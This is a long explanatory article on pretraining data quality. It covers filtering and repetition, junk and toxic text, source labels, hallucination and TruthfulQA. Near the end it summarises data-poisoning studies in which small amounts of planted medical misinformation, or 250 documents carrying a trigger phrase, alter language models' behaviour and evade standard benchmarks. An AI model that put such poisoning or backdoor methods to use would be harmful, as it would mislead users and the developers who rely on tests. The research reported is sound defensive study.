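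Fang and colleagues' result depended on changing the weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. At the usual setting, a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained for ten epochs averaged 0.489 across 22 tasks, compared with 0.550 for the same amount of fresh DCLM-Baseline text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523, recovering a little over half of the loss. They still expect the less strictly filtered dataset to give better results once compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They also found that better datasets tolerate repetition no better than poor ones.

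Repetition does more harm to mixture-of-experts models, a design many recent models use. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, while dense models use all their parameters every time. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained both kinds with the same compute, using 80 million parameters per token in the smallest models. The dense models were little harmed by eight passes through the training text. The mixture-of-experts models' performance began to decline at four passes, and by 32 they did worse than the dense models, which they usually outperform. Sensitivity to repetition depended on the total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token.

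Some techniques partly reduce the harm from repeating training text. Jha and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, let mixture-of-experts models stay ahead of dense ones even beyond 64 passes over the same text, though nothing they tried matched fresh text. Mixing repeated academic papers with fresh web pages also reduced the harm to the model's predictions of academic text. Mixing failed with code, perhaps because code has less in common with web pages. Where mixing works, it gives developers a reason to keep ordinary web text even if they care only about academic papers.

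The best number of passes through a dataset also depends on model size, and recent results are not fully consistent. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a small specialist dataset with general text. For a 520-million-parameter model and a collection of mathematical and scientific text, eight passes gave a lower loss than sixteen and took less training. Yet *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of passes rises moderately as models grow. In that study, the type of text mattered more than model size, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

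### How the best share grows

Repetition is not the only reason to relax a filter. The researchers who trained the 500 models also tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a pool, this time without repeating any text. The best share still grew with compute. For Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's dataset of web pages and synthetic data, they fitted

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the compute in FLOP. For the pool that had passed the RefinedWeb rules, the formula was F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. Here is what the two formulas give:

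| Compute (FLOP) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of the RefinedWeb pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

The researchers think that a larger model can learn something useful from noisier but more varied pages, while a small one needs filtered text. They did not test this interpretation separately.

If the formulas held indefinitely, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ FLOP for the RefinedWeb pool. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, although both datasets come from Common Crawl. The researchers warn that a power law may be the wrong shape close to 100%, and their largest runs in this series used only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Neither pool was raw, so even using 100% of either one leaves out most of what a crawler collects.

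The shift is also slower for the models that companies sell. The formulas above assume that the model grows along with the data, but developers often keep a model fairly small to make it cheaper to run, and train it for much longer than the scaling law recommends. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share to keep grew only as the 0.13 power of the number of training tokens, so it was about 1.35 times as large with ten times as much text.

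### Training on the raw archive

Mohri and colleagues asked what happens if developers stop filtering altogether. They looked for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce at any model size and length of training, whereas most earlier experiments had compared datasets at a fixed compute budget. Their question is close to the one in premise 2.

Training on the whole archive would have taken too much compute, so the researchers drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text saved before 2023. They applied five filters to the smallest sample, ranging from the English filter alone to the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Each filtered version contained only the text that passed its filter, so the strictest had only about 14 million tokens. They then trained dense models of various sizes on each version for many different lengths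 of time, tuning the weight decay for each model. The models across all their experiments had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

Each model's score was its average loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (text written by a language model). All three are much cleaner than raw web text, so the comparison did not favour the raw pool.

Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw pool than on text from any of the four looser filters, and they showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw pool overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough epochs, and larger models did so sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the raw pool. As the compute budget grew, the raw pool went from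 the worst choice to the best, even though the tests were in English and most of its text was not.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The raw pool and the looser filters still beat it, given a large enough model and enough training. This makes it less likely that DCLM-Baseline lost the first test only because 14 million tokens is too little text for any model. Scores on PIQA, ARC-Easy and a test of social reasoning followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

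However, the raw pool did better when the model had very little text for its size, which is when any extra text is most valuable. Even with the full 670 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters had less than one distinct token per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20.

### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool to find out how bad text has to be before it does lasting harm. For the first, they made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents that contained no information. For the second, they took web documents from outside the pool and shuffled the words. In the most extreme version, the mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, so about 11% of it was intact.

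Adding shuffled text or random strings made the smallest model worse, whatever the proportion, but the gap between these mixtures and the clean pool generally narrowed as the models grew. With 330 million parameters, every shuffled-text mixture except the most extreme overtook the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens, and Mohri and his colleagues expect that the last would have done so with more training. The random-string mixtures mostly did not overtake the clean pool.

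Shuffling destroys grammar but leaves related words together. A shuffled page about France still has "France" near "Paris". Because the shuffled pages were new, they gave the model word associations it could not get by rereading the original pool. Adding 20% random strings also slightly improved some results, even though the strings contain no such associations. Mohri and his colleagues suggest that the strings may have made memorization harder, or that their short words and spaces resembled ordinary text. If junk helps mainly by discouraging memorization, then higher weight decay, dropout or synthetic data might work better, and the raw pages would have no special value. The experiments do not show how much of the raw pool's advantage comes from this effect.

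Shuffled text did do lasting harm to predictions at the very start of a document. Nothing there indicates whether the words will come in order, so a model has to allow for both possibilities. A model trained with twice as much shuffled text as normal text was better than the clean-pool model over a whole document, but not on the first token. Larger models should have the same problem, since the information they need has not yet appeared. After a few words, the text indicates which kind of document it is, and the effect becomes negligible.

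These experiments undermine the broad version of premise 2. Repetitive, garbled and irrelevant text harmed small models, but the harm faded as models grew and sometimes turned into a benefit. False statements in otherwise normal prose are different, because nothing marks them as junk. Mohri and his colleagues expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

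### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

The smallest pool was about 360,000 times smaller than the archive it came from. To see how the result changes with scale, Mohri and colleagues compared the raw pool with the RefinedWeb version at several pool sizes. For a model with 1 billion parameters, these are the approximate points at which the raw pool took the lead:

| Raw pool (tokens) | Epochs needed | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
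|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

With a pool 15 times larger, raw data needed about 150 times as much compute to outperform filtered data. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw data did better at a pool size of 670 million tokens but apparently never would at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs for raw data to come out ahead, so this can continue as the archive grows only if the models grow too.

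Two extrapolations suggest that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio in DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four epochs. Each estimates the pool size at which the two datasets would perform equally well for each model size, then fits a line through those estimates.

Mohri and his colleagues estimate, based on xAI's Grok 4, that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The crossing point is therefore about 2,000 times the compute of the largest run they cite and ten times the 2030 forecast. They conclude that filtering remains important while compute is the bottleneck, which is the case for every developer today.

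The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they imply very different training runs and nobody has tried anything close to either. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the archive about 40 times over, while four epochs implies about 170 trillion parameters. Each line also rests on at most five points, one for each model size, so a close fit is easy to get. Some of the crossing points were forecasts, extrapolated from the loss curves of runs that had stopped too early. At more than about 100 epochs, loss sometimes began to rise again, in which case the two curves might never cross.

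Several features of a real training run could move the figure in either direction. The experiments used only dense models, and mixture-of-experts models suffer more from repetition, which should make strict filters lose their advantage sooner. Synthetic data could delay the crossing by giving developers more good text to add to the filtered pages. A small random sample contains far fewer duplicates than the full archive, though Mohri and his colleagues doubt that this would change the general result. The pool also predates the recent growth in machine-written pages. The experiments did not include post-training, so nobody knows whether the benefit of a slightly lower loss on raw text would remain in a finished chatbot.

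The comparison with RefinedWeb also doesn't show that no filter will help, since a looser or better filter might beat both. Jha and colleagues published a partial independent check four months after the original. They mixed DCLM-Baseline with the raw pool in five proportions and trained models that used 80 million parameters per token. When the models made the same number of passes over the data, a higher share of filtered text always gave a lower loss. But because the filter discards about 40 tokens for each one it keeps, they also compared one pass over raw text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, and the raw text did better. They think something between the two extremes would probably do best.

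*CuraWeb* describes one such compromise. The paper reports that standard rules, tuned on general web pages, wrongly discard a lot of specialist material. It drops five of the rules and exempts pages on mathematics, science and code from the rest, though a quality classifier still scores those pages. It estimates that the revised rules keep 90% to 95% of high-quality documents. A filter like this forces much less repetition than DCLM-Baseline does, and could remain useful well beyond the point where a strict filter fails.

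The exact compute level at which filtering stops helping matters less for premise 2 than for a company planning a training run. Developers can avoid most of the harm from junk by filtering below that level and, if the extrapolation is right, can leave the junk in above it. A critic would have to find a range of scales where poor text does harm and no filter can help, and none of these experiments found one for ordinary web junk.

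### Datasets that change the scaling law

Any forecast about filtering assumes researchers know how loss will fall on each dataset. In the scaling law E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as model size N and dataset size D grow. Changes to a model's design mostly affect the coefficients A and B, which shift the curve without changing how steeply it falls. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text and found that changing the data alters the exponents as well.

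A better exponent usually came with a worse coefficient. In one series they applied filters one after another. The first dataset had only a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a page is for a language model to predict. For a later one, they also removed offensive pages, garbled pages and pages with low PageRank, a score that depends on how many important pages link to a page. Their fitted constants for the data term were B = 1,537, β = 0.23 and E = 0.35 for the first dataset, and B = 210, β = 0.161 and E = 0.36 for the more heavily filtered one. For a model so large that its size no longer limits it, those constants give these losses:

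| Training tokens | Lightly filtered | Heavily filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 4.89 | 3.92 |
| 1 trillion | 3.02 | 2.82 |
| 10 trillion | 1.92 | 2.06 |

The heavily filtered dataset was clearly better at 100 billion tokens but worse at 10 trillion, so small experiments would have led a developer to choose the wrong filter for a large run. Stricter filtering did not always have this effect, and the ranking of datasets also depended on whether compute, model size or text was limited. Ardalani and colleagues recommend testing data choices at or near the scale of the final run.

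Removing duplicates looked especially valuable in their projections. Exact duplicates made up 17% of one dataset, and they estimated that removing these would cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well would cut it by another factor of ten. But they put the total reduction at 300-fold, while the two factors multiply to 1,000. This discrepancy suggests that the projections are accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

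Crossing points are even more sensitive. In the table above, the two datasets perform equally well at about 3 trillion tokens, while the longest training runs in the study used 200 billion. If the first dataset's exponent were 0.22 instead of 0.23, the crossing would move to roughly 400 trillion tokens, more than the entire archive that Mohri and his colleagues sampled. Their figure of 10³⁰ FLOP comes from a different kind of fit, but it also depends on extrapolating small differences between curves over many orders of magnitude.

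## Whether poor text uses up a model's capacity

Poor text might also do harm by using up a model's capacity. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argued this in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining data is "total garbage", such as stock tickers, and that "we have to build really big models to compress all that". He thinks most of this compression is memorization that contributes little to thinking.

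Karpathy believes pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up facts, and it develops general procedures, such as continuing a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He would like to keep the procedures and drop most of the facts, leaving a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that reasons well and looks up whatever it doesn't know. To build it, he would have capable models pick out the useful parts of the pretraining text. He would keep some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could not think for long without stopping.

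He also suspects that memory interferes with reasoning. When he wrote his own version of a standard software component, coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that storing unneeded facts uses compute, but not that knowing more makes a model think worse. He writes that a version of himself who was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He predicts that the cognitive core idea will turn out to be wrong, because thinking draws on varied knowledge, and that a billion parameters will be too few. He also argues that stock tickers must be useful, since laboratories could easily filter them out. That last argument is weak, because a laboratory might also leave in text that is merely harmless.

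Researchers can measure whether junk takes up room. It is much harder to test whether a model with fewer facts would reason better.

### Counting the facts in a model

To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024). Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They chose these at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Specifying one of 200 birth cities, for example, takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. All the facts about one person, including a pronoun, come to 47.6 bits.

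The researchers calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on the words that state the facts, excluding filler such as "was born on". If there are 200 possible cities, identifying the right one takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/200 is doing no better than chance and has stored nothing. A probability of 1/4 leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, so the model has stored the other 5.6 bits. Adding up the stored bits over all the facts and names, then dividing by the number of parameters, gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

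The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could use most of these facts to answer questions.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. Even a core of the size Karpathy imagines could hold about 40 million of the invented biographies.

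The researchers then added junk text, so that useful biographies made up one eighth of the training text. The junk described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. The table shows the approximate capacity for useful facts, calculated from the reported reductions.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Appearances of each useful fact | Bits per parameter |
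|---|---|---|
| None (useful text only) | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million other people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million other people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| The same 1,000 people repeatedly | 100 | 1 |

The twentyfold drop in the second row is weaker support for Karpathy than it looks. The models had not memorized the junk either, so it cannot have filled their capacity. It slowed down the learning of useful facts, and longer training recovered most of the loss. However, the run with 1,000 appearances took 80 times as much training as the run in the first row, and it still fell well short of the 2 bits that useful text alone gives after 1,000 appearances.

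The effect on capacity depended heavily on the kind of junk. Text that endlessly restated a few facts wasted compute but left capacity unchanged, while arbitrary details that rarely recurred reduced it. Stock tickers and product serial numbers are probably closer to the harmful kind.

These experiments measured stored facts, so they support part of Karpathy's claim about size. They don't test his suspicion that knowledge interferes with reasoning.

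### Labelling the source

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a simple remedy. They put one special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia page. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity was then half of what it was without junk, instead of a twentieth. When each fact appeared 300 times, capacity returned to 1 bit per parameter. The token distinguished useful biographies from junk at the start of each document, although nothing in the training explicitly identified it as a mark of quality.

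Other researchers have since tried source labels on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the site's domain name before each page for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text so that the finished model works without labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched the average score across nine tests of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

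That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the tenfold gain with invented biographies. The test scores also don't show whether the model stored more facts or just learned faster. And 100 billion tokens is less than 1% of FineWeb, so the benefit in a full-sized training run could be quite different.

The label has to be specific to help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports no speed-up from labels that gave a quality score or a topic. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores helped only when they were finely graded, and that combining a fine score with the web address brought no lasting extra benefit. A coarse label may cover too many different pages to give much information about any of them.

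Labels may also help models answer truthfully. Web filters barely test whether a document is true. *KoCo* (2026) labels each document by its source, its function and how long its content is likely to stay valid. The method improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that adding metadata labels to training text improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. Users don't supply these labels, and a short prompt may contain too little information to make up for the missing label.

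### Why a larger model might cope better

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how a large network could absorb junk that harms a small one. They replace the network with a matrix that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Its rank, the number of independent quantities it can carry from input to output, represents the network's size.

Suppose every page is either good or junk, and the input shows which. The input and the correct output are both (1, 0) for a good page and both (0, 1) for a junk page. Three quarters of the pages are junk.

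A rank-one matrix reduces the input to a single number and multiplies a fixed output pattern by that number. Its average error here is lowest when it gets junk pages exactly right and outputs (0, 0) for good ones. The squared error is then 1 on each good page and 0.25 on average across all pages. Getting only the good pages right would give an average of 0.75. The small model therefore uses all its capacity on junk because there are more junk pages than good ones.

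If the correct output for the good pages were large enough, the best rank-one matrix would fit those pages and ignore the junk instead. With a correct output of (3, 0), for example, ignoring the good pages would add 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the average loss. A rank-two matrix gets both kinds of page right in either case, whatever the proportion of junk.

In these examples the small model drops one kind of page completely, but it mixes the two kinds when their correct outputs overlap. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and junk pages, with correct outputs of (1, 0) for good pages and (0.6, 0.8) for junk. The best rank-one matrix then gives (0.8, 0.4) for both, halfway between the two answers, with a squared error of 0.2 on every page. A rank-two matrix again makes no error.

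For any number of page types, the lowest possible average error with rank r is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ values are the strengths of the independent patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The matrix keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. In the first example the squared strengths are 0.75 and 0.25, so rank one leaves an error of 0.25.

This result agrees with the experiments on random strings and shuffled words, where the harm generally shrank as models grew. It also partly supports Karpathy, because a model trained on junk needs extra rank to handle it. But the calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it leaves out the slow learning that Allen-Zhu and Li observed.

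It also assumes that the input shows which kind of page it comes from, and a source label can help with that. If two equally careful pages complete the same sentence, one with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney", the inputs are identical and extra rank will not separate them.

### Further training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how further training on social media posts affects finished chat models. From a million public Twitter/X posts, they selected junk posts that were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, reposts, replies or quotes. They trained four models on 1.22 million tokens of either kind, then briefly trained them on example instructions and answers.

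The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, including two further comparisons. In the first test, the model answers school science questions by reasoning step by step. In the second, it must find information in a long text. The third measures how far it goes along with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

| Further training text | Science questions | Long text | Harmful requests |
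|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Junk posts lowered scores the most on all three tests. When the junk-trained model got a science question wrong, it had usually answered without reasoning first. But ordinary web pages also lowered the science score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from junk. Much of the decline in reasoning may therefore come from further training itself, whatever the text. The long-text result is harder to explain this way, because web pages lowered that score by only 3.6 points, while junk lowered it by 22.9.

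Llama 3 was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the science questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 4.5 points below its control version after training on junk, and Qwen3 4B scored 3.9 points below its own. The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, using a language model to sort posts by quality. With that definition, Llama 3's science score fell when all the posts were junk but not when a fifth of them were good.

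Xing and colleagues tried several repairs on the damaged Llama 3. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made it less accurate. Criticism from a stronger model brought skipped reasoning back down to about the original level, although the stronger model also supplied some of the thinking. Training on up to 50,000 example instructions helped more than further training on clean web pages, which is not very surprising, since the web pages had also lowered the science score of an undamaged model. Even the best repaired versions remained 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below on long texts.

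A shortage of capacity cannot explain these declines. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size could store about 16 billion bits, and storing 1.22 million tokens word for word would take at most about 21 million. The junk text seems instead to have changed how the model responds.

Further training also differs from pretraining in ways that make junk more harmful. During pretraining, junk is mixed with ordinary pages, and training on those pages counteracts changes that would make the model worse at predicting them. In the study's all-junk runs, the model trained only on viral posts until the instruction training began. The study also started with a finished chat model, which had learned to reason step by step partly through post-training, and training on junk could overwrite that habit.

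The size of the updates also mattered. When the researchers made them ten times smaller, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. They say they were not trying to simulate pretraining from scratch, where a broader mix of text may dilute the junk.

Greater model size gave limited protection. On the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, junk lowered the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by about 5 points, compared with 6 for the smaller model. The larger model had no control run, so some of that drop may again come from the further training itself. The study is a good reason for caution when updating a chatbot on fresh social media posts, but it is weak evidence for premise 2, which concerns text that developers mix into pretraining.

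### Toxic text and later correction

Some toxic text may even be worth the capacity it uses. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how well a model can be corrected later. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, adding enough posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, to make up between 0% and 25% of the text.

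The researchers expected some toxic text to help because of how networks represent concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a rare concept may overlap with unrelated ones. Suppressing the rare concept then damages the others. More examples of a concept can make its direction more distinct, and the researchers confirmed this in a very small artificial network.

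They then tried several ways to make the language models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. Another was preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
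| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text before correction, but less toxic after any of these corrections. Weak steering hardly affected its loss on ordinary web pages. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to 2.6 but raised that loss considerably, from 2.62 to 3.23. Training on good example answers alone lowered toxicity from 49.5 to 37.6 in the model that had learned from 4chan, but only from 41.4 to 39.3 in the model trained on clean text.

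Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and less well above that. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right share by experiment, because the 10% figure comes from small models and a single kind of bad text.

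## Why models state falsehoods, and how far web text is to blame

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods in the training text, and critics who blame web text often have these in mind. Other hallucinations would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The web is very unlikely to contain three different wrong birthdays for one computer scientist, so the model almost certainly made them up.

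### Four causes of a false answer

| Cause | Example | Would true text prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text was wrong | GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis | Mostly |
| The fact was rare or absent | DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai | No |
| The question had no pattern the model could learn | A model without the key "decrypts" a message into plausible nonsense | No |
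| Training and tests rewarded guessing | A model that is 10% sure of a date gives the date instead of "I don't know" | No |

The decryption example is the clearest case of a question without a learnable pattern. People design ciphers so that an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, and training on more text doesn't change that. In milder cases, a pattern exists but the model has failed to learn it. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643, and bad arithmetic on the web is an unlikely cause of the error.

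Counting letters is another example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process text as tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the text did not cause DeepSeek-V3's error.

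These causes often combine. For example, Kalai's birthday rarely appears on the web, it can't be inferred from other facts about him, and the model guessed when it could have declined to answer.

### Popular misconceptions

The best-known evidence against web text is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. A model that predicts what people write should tend to repeat these misconceptions. The best model tested, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250.

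Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

As the mirror example suggests, small models earned some of their truthfulness score by saying little, because the scoring counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which allowed no vague replies, so evasive answers cannot explain the whole trend.

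Lin and colleagues also checked whether the questions were difficult for an unrelated reason, such as odd phrasing. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions. This is good evidence that the models were imitating human errors. The 58% is not a typical error rate, though, because Lin and colleagues wrote more than half the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly.

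Some of the false answers did not come from false text. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. To prevent that answer by cleaning the training text, a developer would have to remove the stories.

In 2021, TruthfulQA was probably the best evidence for premise 2, because it showed a fault that grew with scale. Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much, and recommended training models to do something other than imitate web text.

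The trend has since stopped. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) write in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seem to improve as base models grow, even without post-training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was probably close to human level on a new version of the test with two choices per question. Chat models still score well above base models of similar general ability, so post-training accounts for a good part of the progress. Evans and colleagues are less sure that larger base models do better when they write their own answers.

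High scores on the test have also become harder to interpret. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that used only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The number of negations helped most. This is partly to be expected, because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no", but it lets a model score well without knowing anything about the subject.

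Namjoo and colleagues removed 314 of the 790 question pairs, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen open models kept much the same ranking on the remaining pairs, so the wording had not badly distorted comparisons between them. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and test of hallucination, adds that some of TruthfulQA's official answers are wrong or out of date. Larger models may also be better at exploiting the clues in the wording, which could explain part of the reversed trend. Even so, no recent result suggests that models still become less truthful as they grow.

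### How often web pages contradict exam answers

TruthfulQA concentrates on subjects where people are often wrong. For ordinary exam knowledge, the web seems to be much more reliable. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that shared rare keywords with questions from the MMLU exam. They then had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, was merely related to it or had nothing to do with it. These are the average numbers of pages:

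| Subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In astronomy, about 14 pages supported the correct answer for every page that refuted it. A base model that matched those proportions exactly, and had no other clue about which pages to believe, would give the false answer a probability of about 6%. A model might do better if it could recognize unreliable sources. Most of the matching pages did not address the answer, so for these subjects web text seems to omit the answer more often than it gets it wrong.

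The count is only a rough guide. Keyword matching works best when a question contains very rare words, so Mohri and colleagues chose subjects that had them. Pages with specialist vocabulary may be more accurate than average. The method also misses myths stated in everyday words. A post claiming that the Moon landings were faked might not share a keyword with any astronomy question. A single language model judged the pages, and it could have misread one or made the same mistake as the page's author. A search based on exam questions also shows little about subjects where misinformation is common, such as diets or elections. Mohri and colleagues describe the study as very brief and accept that models trained on the full archive probably learn some inaccuracies.

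### Deliberately planted text

Even if false pages are rare, they might do a lot of damage. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this on The Pile, a public training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, harmful answers rose by 4.8%.

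The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Checking the models' output against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content and required no change to the training text.

A second study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), reports that as few as 250 planted documents could change a model's behaviour, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, but they still changed its behaviour. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model.

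Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the planted behaviour was harmless. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase, but did not learn a false claim. Nobody knows whether the same number of documents would be enough for a larger model or for more dangerous behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

Scale did not repair this damage within the range tested, as premise 2 requires. But this result may not apply to ordinary errors. Nothing else in the training text contradicted the planted behaviour, so adding clean text did not train the model out of it. Common myths, however, are contradicted by pages that correct them, and more text brings more corrections. The medical study is closer to the critics' concern, since other text does contradict medical misinformation, but the study altered text on purpose and the reported effect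 was modest.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

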